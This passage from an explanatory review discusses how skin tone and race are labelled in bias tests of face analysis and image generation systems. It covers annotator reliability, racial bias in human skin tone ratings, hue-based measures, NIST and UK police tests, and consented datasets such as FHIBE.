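The researchers then had trained annotators without special expertise rate the pictures in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Each picture got 25 ratings, five from each country. The median rating was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, whereas two steps chosen at random would be that close only 28% of the time. Annotators in the same country agreed closely, even on badly lit pictures, but ratings again differed between countries.

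Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per picture, two from each of at least five regions, instead of the usual three. They calculate the benefit with a standard formula. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, from 0 to 1, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

On the badly lit pictures, the lowest reliability for any country was 0.82. With ten such ratings, the formula gives 8.2 ÷ 8.38, or about 0.98. The formula assumes that annotators make different mistakes.

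The way researchers present the task can also affect how people annotate skin tone. *Skin Deep* describes an experiment in which 165 annotators in the United States used a slider to mark the lightest and darkest tones that might fit a picture. The choice of Fitzpatrick or Monk colours under the slider had no significant effect on how well annotators agreed. They tended to mark a narrower range when the scale ran from dark to light, though not in every condition.

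They also agreed more about portraits than about close-ups of skin conditions, possibly because a face gives them more information, including clues to the person's race.

### Black and White faces with equally light skin

In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), Cook, Howard and colleagues measured how much race affects these ratings. They work with the Maryland laboratory that had compared photographs with colorimeter readings. They also proposed a ten-step scale, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, based on 2,517 readings of people's faces. Its steps are evenly spaced in lightness, from an L* of 70 down to 20.

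First, 1,747 people rated their own skin on three scales. Then 1,523 people rated photographs of eight others, using either the Monk scale or the new one. Four of the eight were Black and four were White, and the lightest-skinned Black people had about the same measured lightness as the darkest-skinned White people. The race effect in this table is how much darker a Black person's rating was than a White person's when their skin was equally light, converted into units of L*:

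| Scale | Change in L* per step, own skin | Race effect, own skin | Race effect, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 14.7 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| Monk | 7.4 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Colorimetric | 4.9 | 6.0 | 13.3 |

The volunteers' skin ranged in lightness (L*) from about 30 to about 70. By these figures, the ratings of people at opposite ends of that range would differ by about eight steps on the new scale, five on Monk's and three on Fitzpatrick's. The new scale therefore picks up smaller differences in lightness. Its colours were also closer to people's measured skin, but that comparison favoured it because the researchers had designed it from readings taken with the same kind of instrument.

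The race effect is the more important finding. On both scales, annotators rated Black people in photographs about two steps darker than White people with equally light skin. Black, White, Asian and Hispanic annotators all did this. On the new scale, the average rating was below 4 for every picture of a White person and above 4 for every picture of a Black person, so a tester who divided the pictures at 4 would have sorted them by race.

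Annotators may have used race as a clue when they weren't sure about the lighting. That could work reasonably well on average, because Black people usually have darker skin than White people. But it would fail for light-skinned Black people, whom skin tone labels were meant to distinguish from darker-skinned Black people.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only eight faces. Thousands of ratings can show precisely how people see those eight, but another eight might give a different figure. Still, the finding is a serious problem for Schumann and colleagues' advice, because the bias remained even though each picture got about 250 ratings on each scale from a varied group of people.

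The two teams also disagree about what a correct label is. Schumann and colleagues wanted labels based on how people perceive skin tone, which suits studies of how people treat one another. Cook and colleagues wanted to measure how much light the skin reflects, which is more useful for checking whether a camera underexposes someone's face.

Unlike a program that averages pixels, human annotators can evidently allow for a picture that is too bright or too dark. The same person's skin could differ in lightness by about 23 units of L* between two cameras' pictures, but the annotators' ratings changed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6.

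Using an instrument avoids both problems, but testers need access to the people in the pictures. Pangelinan (2024), in *The CHROMA FIT Dataset*, says that the Maryland group hasn't released its photographs and colorimeter readings to other researchers. Medical researchers can take such readings more easily because they see their subjects in person. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity* used two instruments alongside the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales, partly to show that a person's race category doesn't reveal their skin pigment.

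### Red and yellow skin

All these scales mainly run from light to dark. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, add a second measurement, the hue angle, which runs from red to yellow:

hue = arctan(b* / a*), in degrees

Here b* is the blue-to-yellow measure used in the typology angle, and a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive). A woman whose skin has an a* of 16 and a b* of 16 has a hue of 45°. Another woman whose skin is equally light but has an a* of 9 and a b* of 18 has a hue of about 63°. Thong and colleagues separate red from yellow at 55°, so the first woman would be in the red group and the second in the yellow, although a scale of lightness would put them together.

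To test whether skin hue matters, researchers used an image generator to edit 30,000 celebrity portraits. When they made the skin redder but kept its lightness about the same, programs more often detected smiles that weren't there. A tester who recorded only lightness would have missed this effect. Microsoft's program correctly classified 80.8% of the unsmiling faces before the change and 69.8% after it. Amazon's accuracy on these faces fell from 93.7% to 86.4%.

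Their evidence on face recognition is weaker. One program, FaceNet, was 94.9% accurate for redder skin and 93.8% for yellower skin, but the test had only 1,000 pairs of pictures, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The same experiment included gender classification, where hue made little difference but lightness did. These are the percentages of women and men that each program misclassified:

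| Program | Women, unchanged | Women, darkened | Men, unchanged | Men, lightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.3% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Microsoft | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| Clarifai | 4.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 19.9% |
| FairFace | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 12.4% |

("Unchanged" pictures had also been through the image generator, but without a change of skin colour.)

All four programs were more likely to answer "male" when the skin was darker and "female" when it was lighter. Most of the errors in Gender Shades went in the same direction. This result counts against Balakrishnan and colleagues' conclusion that skin tone has a negligible effect, but darkening the skin added less than 2.5 percentage points to any program's error rate on women, far less than the gaps that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

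Thong and colleagues acknowledge that the generator also altered backgrounds and the direction of people's eyes. If women in its training pictures tended to have paler skin and more make-up than men, lightening a man's skin could also have made his face look more feminine. So the result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more careful edits, but it doesn't prove that skin tone alone caused the errors.

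In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared two ways of grouping people by skin tone, lightness with hue and the typology angle, on the same emotion recognition program and pictures. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.08 with lightness and hue and 0.05 with the angle. They suggest that the angle may hide real differences by putting people in the wrong groups.

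Their results can't show this. Only 52 of the 2,864 test pictures were in their dark group, spread over eight emotions, so a few faces could change the figures a lot. The two methods also used very different cutoffs for dark skin. A face with an L* of 45 and a b* of 18 has a typology angle of about −16°, which counted as dark, but their own method normally required an L* below 37. Hue affected the grouping only through an extra rule for brown skin. The study does show that the choice of measure can change the size of the gap reported for the same software.

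### Government and police tests

NIST still tests face recognition programs as developers submit them, and it groups people by sex, age and region of birth. For each program, it sets one threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.003%. It then measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. On the same page, NIST says false matches come mainly from similarities between people's faces and occur even in excellent pictures.

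For its 2019 study, NIST used photographs from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, whose records gave each person's age, sex and either race or country of birth. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) explains that the study used country of birth because only the mug shots had race labels, and adds that country of birth is also useful in itself when the software is for travel. A border agency may well care more about how well a program works for Nigerian passport holders than for people with type VI skin.

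NIST's approach can reveal large gaps. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites a later NIST report in which the threshold was set so that Polish men aged 35 to 50 had one false match in 25,000 comparisons. At that threshold, Nigerian women aged 65 and over had about one in 35, a rate roughly 700 times as high. Most Nigerian women have dark skin, so this is important evidence about darker-skinned women, but it can't separate the effect of skin tone from those of age and face shape. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the gaps persisted in the latest results.

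British police tests sort people into broad ethnic groups. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live face recognition used by two police forces on Asian, Black and White volunteers. It found no significant differences between the groups at the recommended threshold, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds.

The laboratory also tested the program that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The results came out in December 2025. At one setting, the program wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people who weren't in the database, 4.0% of those for Asian people and 0.04% of those for White people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

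Those figures are more useful for police work than a breakdown by skin tone alone would be, since British police already record the ethnicity of people they stop and arrest. But they can't show whether a dark-skinned Black woman is at greater risk than a light-skinned one.

The 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups in tests of face recognition and other biometric systems. It deals with both social categories and measured physical features, so two testers could follow it and still report different labels.

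Testers usually record either skin tone or race. The main exception is the US Department of Homeland Security, which recorded both in its kiosk tests. It could do this because the volunteers were there in person, whereas NIST works with millions of existing photographs, which don't show skin tone reliably.

### Collections made with consent

Some newer face datasets use paid participants who gave their consent. Meta's Casual Conversations contains videos of 3,011 people in the United States, and its second version covers 5,567 people in seven countries. Both versions record skin tone but not race. Participants gave their own age and gender, but annotators labelled their skin tone, using the Fitzpatrick scale in the first version and both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales in the second.

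Schumann and colleagues explain such a mixture by arguing that only participants can say what their gender is, but observers should judge skin tone as other people perceive it. Cook and colleagues' experiment makes that reasoning less convincing, because observers' skin tone ratings also depend on what race they think someone is.

Sony AI released its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025, with about 10,300 pictures of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own pronouns, skin colour and ancestry (the part of the world their family comes from), so nobody had to guess these from a picture. Recording ancestry avoids national race categories, but a tester who wanted results for Black Americans as a group would have to work out which answers to combine.

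With FHIBE, testers can compare women of similar skin colour but different ancestry, which PPB's labels did not allow. They can also check other explanations for differences in accuracy. Sony AI found that some programs were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. FHIBE's main limit is its size. If half the participants were women and a fifth of those had very dark skin, there would be only about 200 such women to divide by ancestry.

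### Image generators

Researchers now use the same labels to study programs that create faces. They count how many people of each kind a program creates rather than measuring errors, because a generated person has no true gender or skin tone that the program could get wrong.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Each program made 400 pictures per phrase, 3,200 in all. DeepFace, a free face analysis program, labelled gender and race. A separate method corrected the colours, measured skin colour and matched it to the nearest step on each of three skin tone scales, including Monk's and Fitzpatrick's.

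DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as White, but their skin tones differed. About 90% of GPT's people were closest to Fitzpatrick type I or II, while most of Gemini's pictures of "a person" were closest to type III or darker. Gemini's average on the Monk scale was also darker for all four phrases. Balestri suggests that make-up accounts for part of the difference, since Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks.

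The two kinds of label also contradict each other. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 people as Black, but the colour measurements put only about four of the 1,600 at type IV and none at types V or VI. At least 34 of the people it labelled Black therefore had skin measured as type III or lighter. For Gemini, the colour measurements put about 33 people at types V and VI, but DeepFace labelled no one as Black.

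This many mismatches between skin tone and race labels suggest that at least one of the methods was often wrong, even though some light-skinned people are Black and some dark-skinned people aren't. The colour correction may have made dark skin too light, or DeepFace may have misjudged people's race. DeepFace is also a poor choice for counting darker-skinned women, since *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that it got the gender of most generated Black women wrong. Having both labels didn't solve these problems, but it gave readers a reason to doubt the results that they wouldn't have had with only one.

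### What can a reader learn about darker-skinned women?

Gender Shades gave a direct answer for three products: the share of darker-skinned women that each one misclassified. These are the closest answers available from the tests and collections that researchers and governments use now:

| Test or collection | What it records | What a reader can learn about darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's running tests | Sex, age, region of birth | False match rates for women born in regions such as West Africa |
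| UK police database test | Sex, ethnic group | False match rates for Black women as a group |
| Homeland Security kiosk tests | Sex, race, measured skin colour | How failures rise as skin gets darker, and whether race or sex adds anything |
| Casual Conversations | Gender, age, perceived skin tone | Error rates for darker-skinned women, if a tester calculates them |
| FHIBE | Pronouns, ancestry, skin colour | The same, with a comparison by ancestry |
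| Balestri's image generator study | Gender, race and skin tone, all estimated by software | Very little, because it gives no count of them |

The first three are about face recognition or the cameras that supply it with pictures, so they don't measure how often a product classifies darker-skinned women as men. The two collections could be used to measure this, but only if someone runs gender classifiers on them and publishes the results by gender and skin tone together. Elobaid's test of AI models on Casual Conversations did not do this.
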